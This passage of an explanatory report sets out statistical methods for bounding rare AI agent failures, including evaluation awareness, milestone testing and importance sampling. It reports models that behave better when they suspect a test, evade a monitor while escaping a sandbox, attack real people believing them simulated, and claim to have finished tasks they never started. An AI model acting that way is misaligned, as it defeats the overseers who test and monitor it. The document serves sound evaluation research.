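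GPT-4.1 also judged that the agent broke down before reaching the dangerous part of the task in 42.4% of the runs, while the experts put this at 20.7%. Counting such runs can make zero failures look like stronger evidence of safety than they are. If an agent can't log in to the file server in 80 of 200 runs, only 120 runs test whether it deletes the wrong files after logging in, and the upper bound on the rate of wrong deletions in those runs is 2.5% instead of 1.5%. A later version that logs in reliably would have more chances to delete the wrong files.

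Programs that inspect the final state of the files miss harmful attempts that don't succeed. For an agent using GPT-4o, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 66% of the relevant runs when GPT-4.1 judged them and in 33% when a program did. But in 6% of tasks the program found real damage in a run that GPT-4.1 had judged safe, so using both methods catches more unsafe behaviour than using either alone.

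Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 128 of 160 agent runs, or 80%. Where they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in 85% of cases. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave its annotators a specific safety criterion for each case, and they agreed on 210 of 216 runs, or 97%. The automated verdict differed from theirs on 8 of those 210.

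High agreement does not guarantee high sensitivity. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a failure, a grader that calls every run safe agrees with a perfect one 99% of the time and detects nothing. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in two human annotators, who agreed on 72 of 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, and nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. A report of zero failures should therefore state how many known failures the grader was tested on and what share it caught.

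That share can vary with the kind of failure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three language models with the majority verdict of three people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed well with the people on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have or damaged its environment. They did poorly on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything the agent did through a long log. A grader's sensitivity to forbidden file access is weak evidence of how well it would detect an agent that slowly drifts from its instructions.

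## Carrying a test result over to deployment

With 200 independent trials and a perfect grader, the company's upper bound of 1.49% is sound, but only for the mix of tasks it tested. Let Q be the test distribution, P the deployment distribution, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in situation x. Both failure rates are averages of f, with different weights:

- failure rate in the test = Σ Q(x) · f(x)
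- failure rate in deployment = Σ P(x) · f(x)

A bound on the failure rate in testing does not by itself bound the failure rate in deployment. Kaur proves this with an agent that always fails in one situation, A, and never fails elsewhere. Its failure rate equals the probability of A, which is Q(A) in the test and P(A) in deployment, and Q(A) can be close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1.

For the company, A might be a folder that a colleague is editing at the same time. If this happens in 1 test task in 10,000 but in half of real tasks, the agent has a 98% chance of passing all 200 trials. Once deployed, it will wrongly delete files in half of its tasks. Even a test of 2,995 trials from the same distribution would probably miss the problem.

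### Linking the two distributions

To carry the bound over, the company needs a limit on how much more common any situation is in deployment than in the test. If P(x) is at most M · Q(x) for every situation x, then

Σ P(x) · f(x) ≤ M · Σ Q(x) · f(x),

so the deployment rate is at most M times the test rate. If no situation is more than five times as common in deployment, 200 clean trials give an upper bound of 7.4% for deployment. A smaller multiple would not be safe, because all the failures could lie in situations that are exactly five times as common. To support a deployment limit of 1 in 1,000, the company has to show a test rate below 1 in 5,000, which takes 14,978 clean trials instead of 2,995.

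If the test leaves out a situation that occurs in deployment, no value of M gives a bound by itself. The company can still get one if it knows that such situations make up at most a share ε of real use. In the worst case the agent always fails in them, so the deployment failure rate is at most M times the test failure rate, plus ε. With M at 5 and ε at 2%, the bound is 9.4%, and further testing on the same tasks cannot bring it below 2%.

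The argument also assumes that f is the same in testing and deployment. The agent must have the same tools, settings and memory in both, and nothing about the test may change how it behaves. M has to come from evidence about real use. Before release, the company could look at what its staff did in the shared folders over the past year, though staff may ask an agent for things they never did by hand.

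### Ordinary, unusual and hostile use

The company can divide its agent's use into parts and bound each separately, instead of looking for one M. The parts might be ordinary use, such as everyday tidying; unusual use, such as full disks or two people editing at once; and hostile use, where someone plants instructions in a document to make the agent delete files. In hostile use, one trial is a whole attack campaign.

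Suppose the company tests each part and sees no failures. For 95% confidence in all three bounds together, it allows each bound a 1.67% chance of error, which gives an upper bound of about 4.1/n on each part's failure rate.

| Part | Share of use | Clean trials | Upper bound for the part | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 2,000 tasks | 0.20% | 0.192% |
| Unusual | 5% | 800 tasks | 0.51% | 0.026% |
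| Hostile | 1% | 20 campaigns | 18.5% | 0.185% |
| All use | 100% | | | 0.403% |

Hostile use is only 1% of the total but accounts for nearly half of the overall bound. Twenty more campaigns without a failure would lower that bound to 0.32%, about as much as 2,000 more ordinary tasks would.

The company could get a lower overall bound, 0.11%, by drawing all 2,820 trials from the real mix, but that bound would hold only while the mix stayed the same. With separate bounds, the company can recalculate the overall bound when the mix changes, without testing again. If hostile use rose to 10% and ordinary use fell to 85%, the overall bound would be 2.1%.

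Even with the use divided up, the 800 unusual tasks still have to resemble the unusual situations staff will run into, and the 20 campaigns have to resemble the real attacks.

### How far tests differ from use

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

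These figures don't give a value for M, because similar texts can differ greatly in how often they occur. Kaur also stresses that the real queries represent ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

Ordinary requests can also fall outside a benchmark in ways that matter for safety. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in three agent safety benchmarks. They turned the benchmark cases into short safety rules, added these to the agent's instructions, and then had a language model invent new scenarios with the same tools and no attacker. In one kind of scenario, the agent looks something up, finds several matches and picks one without asking.

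Even with all the rules in place, the agents behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new scenarios. This figure is not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment, because Chen and colleagues designed the scenarios to cause trouble, and their main experiments used older, cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini. But it shows that an agent can follow every rule implied by a benchmark and still fail in plausible situations that the benchmark leaves out.

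Even the wording of a request can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt to trick the target model, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. The chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, they found:

| Model | Chance of a harmful answer, original wording | Chance for the most harmful rewording |
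|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

A tester who sent the original wording to Phi-4 200 times would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but a user who happened to use the other wording would get one in about five tries.

The table gives the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the chance less. Some of the rewritten requests are also slightly more pointed than the originals. The models were small and answered single questions without tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But wording has to count as part of the situation x, and a test that uses only one wording of each request leaves out all the others. The company would do better to test requests as its staff type them than to write tidy versions.

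### Attackers who search for failures

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the instructions an attacker might plant would make the agent delete files. A test of 200 random instructions would show no failures 82% of the time. An attacker who tries 3,000 random instructions on a private copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. A skilled attacker, who learns from each attempt, would need fewer tries.

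A test with fixed attacks measures the average success rate over those attacks. An attacker who searches cares only about the best attack they can find, and a low average is weak evidence about how often that one succeeds. The attacker chooses P after the tester has fixed Q, and can put all of P on a situation the test almost never samples, so no M chosen beforehand is safe.

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the strength of the attacks used to test it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used to flag harmful behaviour by agents. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the attacks. As they optimised one type of attack, the share of harmful attempts the monitor missed rose from 0.5% to 20.8%. An evaluator who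 had tested only the weakest version would have reported that the monitor misses 1 attempt in 200, when it could miss 1 in 5. The researchers had developed the attacks on other monitors, so a real attacker might not need access to the monitor they want to evade.

Griffin and colleagues caution that the higher figure does not automatically apply to deployment. Artificial attacks can contain giveaways that affect the monitor's verdict, so someone has to argue that they resemble the behaviour the monitor will face. Similarly, the company's 20 clean campaigns bound the success rate only for attackers with similar skill, time and access. A team with a month may do far better than testers who had a day.

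### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it recognises the test. Suppose it recognises a share r of test runs, never fails in those, and fails at rate p in the rest and in deployment. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − r)p, so n trials without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/(n(1 − r)). For the company's 200 runs, the bound rises from 1.5% to 3.0% if r is 50%, and to 15% if r is 90%. If the agent recognises every test, no number of runs of the same kind gives a bound.

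Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

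The 96% can't be used as r, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct an upper bound for the effect of awareness.

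*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much models change their behaviour when told that they are being tested. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

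Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost no runs on most tasks in peralice's wider benchmark, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Someone who relied on the near-zero results from the other tasks would have been badly misled about that one.

Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct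 and in the other when it was incorrect.

This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose. It also means testers can't apply a standard correction. The deployment rate may be lower than the test rate for some models and tests, and much higher for others.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour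 as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Testers who excluded such runs could report zero failures when there had been several.

### Realistic tests and monitoring after release

Testers can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by building it from real work. The company could copy last month's requests and folders, including the misnamed files and half-finished edits. This also brings M closer to 1, because the test tasks come from real use. But testers can't rule out recognition just by reading what the agent writes, since, as cheema notes, a model's awareness of a test may be visible only in its internal workings.

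OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployment, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and monitoring during training and real use. Hsu and Arnesen add that OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between behaviour in tests and in production.

Monitoring after release avoids having to choose a test distribution, because every run is a draw from the deployment distribution. If the company gave the agent to a few staff and saw no failures in 5,000 independent runs, the upper bound on the failure rate for their use would be 0.06% with a perfect monitor and 0.12% with one that caught half of all failures. Other staff may use the agent differently. A failure would also do real harm, so this kind of evidence suits only failures the company can reverse.

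The monitor's sensitivity in deployment is hard to establish. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

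The company also has to decide what its logs should record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Their conservative Bayesian method gives the same result whether or not the log records which kind of failure occurred, as long as there are no failures, but the distinction matters a great deal after one failure. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who takes the kind of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who only counts failures. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of additional correct decisions is enough.

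Interventions make the logs harder to interpret. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether it needed to brake, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. When the company's monitor blocks a deletion, someone has to work out whether the deletion would have been wrong. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to one set of operating conditions, such as dry city streets by day, and to the period between significant software updates or changes of environment. For the company's agent, a new model version or a connection to a new file server would end that period.

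## Judging a long task from clean tests of its stages

Some safety tests measure whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network or copy itself to another server. Testers then count the agent's successes, and a clean record means it never succeeded. The rule of three still applies, but complete successes may be too rare for testers to observe, and each run may take hours.

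In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing such tasks in stages. Their *milestone method* divides a task into steps that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, the testers prepare a state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and start the agent there. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain, the chance of completing the whole task is then a product:

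P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone k, given k − 1).

If an agent has a 10% chance at each of four milestones, it completes the task about once in 10,000 tries. Ten tests of each milestone would produce about one success per milestone, so 40 short tests can reveal an ability that might not show up in thousands of complete runs.

### What a failed attempt erases

The product gives the chance of completing the task in one pass, but an agent in use may try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a clean record at every milestone implies about such an agent. In the paper's model, the agent has a budget of B attempts, each at a single milestone, and its chance of completing the task depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

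Under *full reset*, every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, as when defenders detect an intruder and lock it out. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p:

1. The agent needs an unbroken streak of k successes.
2. The streak can begin at any of B − k + 1 points in the budget.
3. At each point, the chance that the next k attempts all succeed is p^k.
4. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − k + 1) · p^k, or about B · p^k when B is much larger than k.

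Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as when a stolen password goes on working. A failure costs it only the attempt:

1. The agent needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts.
2. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts those are.
3. For each choice, the chance that all k succeed is p^k.
4. The chance of completing the task is therefore about (Bp)^k/k!, as long as Bp is small.

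If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of four milestones and gets 100 attempts, its probability of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and roughly 1 in 250,000 under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the probability under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

### What 40 clean tests support

Suppose testers run ten tests at each of four milestones and see no successes. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within its budget. The calculation has three steps:

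1. Find the success rates that the record does not exclude. These are the rates at which the chance of 40 clean tests is at least 2.5%.
2. Among those, find the rates that make one complete pass most likely. They turn out to be equal, so (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 and p is 8.81%.
3. Multiply the four rates. The chance of one complete pass is at most 0.0881^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

Equal rates are the worst case for a single pass because a higher rate at one milestone means the others must be lower. If the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time at one milestone, the chance of ten clean tests there would already be only 2.5%, so the other three rates would have to be zero.

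Under full reset, (B − 3) · 0.0881^4 must be at most 1%, which allows up to 169 attempts. Under full retention, an agent with these rates has a 0.82% chance of four successes in 10 attempts and a 1.20% chance in 11, so the record supports only 10 attempts. If the same agent kept its progress and made 169 attempts, it would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

The limit of 169 is slightly lower than it needs to be. An agent that passes a milestone or two before failing uses up several attempts at once, which leaves fewer points at which a complete streak can begin. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof that covers all the success rates the record allows. If the budget instead counts whole tries from the beginning, each ending at the first failure, the limit is 166 tries.

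More tests help far more under full reset:

| Clean tests at each of four milestones | Attempts supported, full reset | Attempts supported, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest success rate consistent with the record. For a task with four milestones, doubling the tests therefore permits about 16 times as many attempts under full reset, but only about twice as many under full retention.

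The record of ten clean tests at each of four milestones comes from Phuong and colleagues, who tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a task called "Implement paper". Without help, both models failed all ten tests at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete try succeeds, and made no claim about repeated attempts. Their bound is Bayesian and uses uniform priors, so it is not directly comparable with the 1 in 16,600 above. The budgets of 169 and 10 assume that Phuong and colleagues fixed the number of tests in advance, that the outcomes were independent, and that the agent's behaviour in use follows the calculation's model. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the budgets as a conditional calculation and make no claim about what the Gemini models could do.

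### How many tests to run, and on which milestones

To plan a test, the calculation runs backwards. Let ε be the highest acceptable chance that the agent completes the task, with α again the accepted risk of false certification. Under full reset, a common success rate of (ε/B)^(1/k) would put the agent right at the limit. Excluding a rate p takes about ln(1/α)/p clean tests in total, so the testers need about

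- ln(1/α) · (B/ε)^(1/k) tests under full reset
- ln(1/α) · B/(k! · ε)^(1/k) tests under full retention.

For four milestones, a million attempts, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, this requires about 1,200 tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. At the $2 a run assumed earlier, those tests would cost $2,400 and $32 million. Testing only complete tries would take about 37 billion tests even under full reset.

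Many real tasks fall between the two rules, with some points at which the agent's progress is saved. The milestones between two such points form a segment, and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment. A segment of ℓ milestones takes about 1/p^ℓ attempts to complete, so a large budget makes short segments nearly certain while long ones remain unlikely. If a segments remain unlikely and they contain K milestones between them, the number of tests needed is about

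ln(1/α) · (B^a/(a! · ε))^(1/K).

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes very small, no valid plan can do appreciably better than this. They also prove that any plan that does as well must divide its tests equally among those K milestones and run almost none at the rest. Under full reset or full retention, that means running the same number of tests at every milestone, provided the task as a whole remains unlikely.

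For example, suppose the first three milestones form one segment, the fourth is its own segment, the budget is 10,000 attempts and the limit is 1%. The agent is at the limit when its success rate at each milestone is about 1%. At that rate, the fourth milestone takes about 100 attempts, so the agent will almost certainly pass it if it gets that far, and testing it adds little. The first three together take about a million attempts. The testers should run 123 tests at each of these three, or 369 in all.

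A segment that takes about as many attempts as the whole budget needs some tests, but fewer per milestone than the harder segments. Testers also need fewer tests if every failure forces the agent to repeat steps that always succeed, such as scripted setup. In one six-step example with full reset, counting the attempts lost to this repetition cuts the number of tests from 78 to 63. Testers have to choose the milestones, like the number of tests, before they see any results.

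### Other routes and easier states

These results hold only if the agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten multi-step tasks, most of them from GAIA and chosen because each step depended on the last. They compared 100 complete runs per task with an estimate from 100 tests per milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was consistently too low because the agents had found other orders and routes.

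For some tasks, nobody can list the milestones in advance. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting any way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Clean tests along a route that the designers had imagined would have put no upper limit on the chance of attacks like these.

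The prepared states must also be no harder for the agent than the states it reaches in use. An agent that has reached the third milestone on its own may have learned how the network is laid out, while one that starts there has to find out. Testers could avoid this difference by starting from states the agent reached itself, but if the agent has never passed a milestone, someone else has to build the states beyond that milestone.

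Another approach is to score milestones within one continuous run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, by grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones. The agent then faces only states it has reached itself. But if every run stops after the fourth milestone, the testers learn nothing about the last five, which could each be easy.

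Clean tests don't show which reset rule will apply in use either. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real defenders might undo all of an intruder's progress or none of it. Testers who don't know which rule will apply can use the full-retention figure, because losing progress never helps the agent in this model.

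An agent may also fail a stage because it doesn't try. AISI's *RepliBench* separately tests the abilities an agent would need to spread copies of itself across the internet, such as obtaining its own weights and paying for servers. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had not started. If the same model cooperates in use, its success rate will be higher than in the tests. AISI therefore concludes only that, "under the model we are considering", a system that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate.

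### A shared cause of success

The chance of success at each milestone has to stay below the tested rate after every possible history of earlier attempts, not just on average. The agent may have a memory, adapt its plans or take advice from a user, as long as none of this pushes the chance above that rate.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with two milestones, two attempts and full retention. In some campaigns (full sets of attempts), a hidden cause is present and every attempt succeeds. In the rest, it is absent and every attempt fails. For instance, 1 in 100 networks might have a default administrator password that opens everything, while the others are secure. In tests that use a fresh network each time, the success rate would be 1% at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%, because an agent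 that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

The same cause would undo most of the benefit of testing in stages. For the 40 clean tests, the bound on one complete pass was 1 in 16,600, but if a shared cause could determine the outcome of all four milestones, the bound would be 8.8%, the same as for 40 clean runs of the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software that fails only when all its components fail. If the failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately supports no stronger claim than testing the whole system.

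Testers can't detect a shared cause from a clean record, just as they can't tell from one how strongly runs of the same scenario are related. They have to look for a shared cause in the task itself, for example by asking whether one password or one software flaw would get the agent past several milestones.

### New versions of a model

Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 90% of the time, without retries, completes all of them 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 19% of the time.

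In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower, another of the institute's simulated networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. When attacks succeed this often, testers can measure the success rate from complete runs. The change was even more abrupt on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

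## Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Testing in stages requires a task with milestones. A wrongful deletion may have none, because an agent can be tidying files normally and then delete the wrong folder with a single command. If that happens once in 10,000 runs, the company would need tens of thousands of runs to see a few cases.

In *importance sampling*, testers run a *proposal*, an altered version of the agent that fails more often. They then weight each failure by how likely that run is under the real agent relative to the proposal, so a failing run that is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The method is much older than language models. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) gives blackouts and the collapse of an insurance company as examples of rare events it suits.

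### How the weights correct the count

Let P(y) be the probability that the real agent produces run y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let f(y) be 1 if the run contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The real agent's failure rate, p, is then:

1. p = Σ P(y) · f(y), by definition
2. p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · f(y), after multiplying and dividing by Q(y)
3. p = the average of w(y) · f(y) over runs drawn from the proposal, where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

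The testers therefore draw N runs from the proposal, add up the *weights* w(y) of the runs that failed, and divide by N. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate, but a single estimate can still be far off.

The same ratio, P/Q, linked the test distribution to the deployment distribution, but the company knew only that the ratio was at most M, so it had to assume the worst case. Here the testers can calculate the ratio for every run, because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one.

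Step 2 works only if Q(y) is above zero for every failing run that the real agent could produce. This is the *support condition*. If the proposal can never issue a certain command, the sum omits failures involving that command, however many runs we sample. Angell and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires that the proposal can produce everything the real model can. Most language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the condition is usually easy to meet. Failures that have an extremely small but nonzero probability under the proposal are a harder problem.

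The ideal proposal is Q(y) = P(y) · f(y)/p. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the real agent. Every weight then equals p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Owen calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable", because building it requires p, the number the testers want to estimate. They could imitate it by running the real agent and discarding every run without a failure, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that would take an average of 10,000 runs per failure.

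### A worked example

Suppose the company's agent wrongly deletes files in 1 run in 10,000. The testers build a proposal that does so in half its runs, with the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as in the real agent. Each failing run then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. In 500 runs the testers see about 250 failures, whose weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

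If the proposal fails in a share r of its runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by the true rate) is

√((1 − r)/(rN)).

With r at one half and N at 500, this is 4.5%. For ordinary sampling, r is the true failure rate, so the same accuracy takes about 5 million runs. At $2 a run, ordinary sampling costs $10 million, while importance sampling costs $1,000 plus the cost of building the proposal. The saving grows as failures become rarer. For a failure rate of one in a billion, an equally good proposal would still need only 500 runs, while ordinary sampling would need 500 billion.

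### A kind of failure that the proposal misses

Now suppose the agent wrongly deletes files for two reasons. In 10% of these failures it confuses two similar file names, and in the other 90% it makes a mistake while setting up a temporary folder. The testers know only about the first cause. They build a proposal that confuses file names in half its runs but makes the temporary-folder mistake in only one in a million.

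The testers again see about 250 failures in 500 runs. Each now has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000, and the estimate comes to 1 in 100,000. The results look just as precise as before:

| | Proposal with the right mix of failures | Proposal that misses one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 500 runs | about 250 | about 250 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Relative error calculated from the results | 4.5% | 4.5% |
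| True relative error over many repetitions | 4.5% | about 4,000% |

The estimate is still unbiased. A temporary-folder failure would have a weight of 0.00009/0.000001, or 90, so a single one among the 500 runs would raise the estimate to about 18%. This happens in about 1 test in 2,000. The other 1,999 give roughly 1 in 100,000, and the average over all 2,000 is the true rate of 1 in 10,000. A company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate about a tenth of the true rate.

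Yang and colleagues divide the error into two parts that explain this result:

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term in the brackets is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second depends on χ², which measures how far the proposal's mix of failures is from the real agent's. The two terms are 1 and 0 for the good proposal, and 1 and about 810,000 for the bad one. Ordinary sampling with 500 runs has a relative error of about 450%, so the bad proposal is much less accurate than using no proposal.

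Because the weights are never negative, the estimate can't fall below zero. An unbiased estimate with this property will reach 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least one twentieth of the estimate, whatever proposal distribution they use. But a safety claim needs an upper bound, and importance sampling has no comparable guarantee for that.

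### Effective sample size and what it misses

Statisticians often check a set of weights by calculating its effective sample size:

(Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size is N when all N weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. It plays the same role as the effective number of trials for related runs, but here information is lost because the weights are unequal.

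Owen illustrates the check by estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. The average is about 18 days. A first proposal made every task four times as long. In 10,000 simulations the effective sample size was only 4.9, and one simulation carried 43% of the total weight. A second proposal lengthened only the four tasks that most directly determine the finishing date. With 200,000 simulations, it gave an estimate of about 1 in 31,000 with a relative error of 1.1%. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 240 million simulations for that accuracy.

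The second proposal gave a very good estimate, although its effective sample size was 7,470, less than 4% of the simulations. The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends on the simulations that failed, so the weights across all the simulations are a poor guide to it. Yang and colleagues also calculate the effective sample size among the failures alone.

The company couldn't tell from either version of the effective sample size that its bad proposal had missed a kind of failure. All 250 failures that the proposal produced have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 250, the highest possible. Across all 500 runs it is also about 250, as it would be for the good proposal. Another common check is whether the weights of all the runs average 1, but the missing failures lower that average by only 0.00009, too little to notice. Failures of the missed kind have very large weights,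 but these don't enter the formula until such a failure occurs. Yang and colleagues warn that the error from missed failures can be arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

A proposal that learns from the failures it has already found is especially prone to this. In another of Owen's examples, a failure occurs when either of two independent quantities gets too large. The learning procedure moves toward one of them and never explores the other, so the estimate is about half the true probability.

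One remedy is to build a separate proposal for each known kind of failure and draw runs from all of them. Owen mentions a study of the electrical grid that covered about 5,000 ways it could fail. This method covers only known kinds of failure. To guard against the others, testers can draw a share α of the runs from the real agent, which limits every weight to 1/α. If 10% of the company's 500 runs came from the real agent, a temporary-folder failure would have a weight of about 9 instead of 90. But 99.5% of tests would still contain no such failure, because 50 ordinary runs are far too few to find one that occurs 9 times in 100,000.

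### Results on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with a simple event, in which a small model given a random input outputs one particular rare token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The target rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, across eight kinds of input.

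Wu and Hilton's benchmark established the true rates from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 model calls, too few to expect the target token even once from ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which favoured inputs leading to the target token, did better than both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolate from common outputs. It failed when the search found no input that produced the target.

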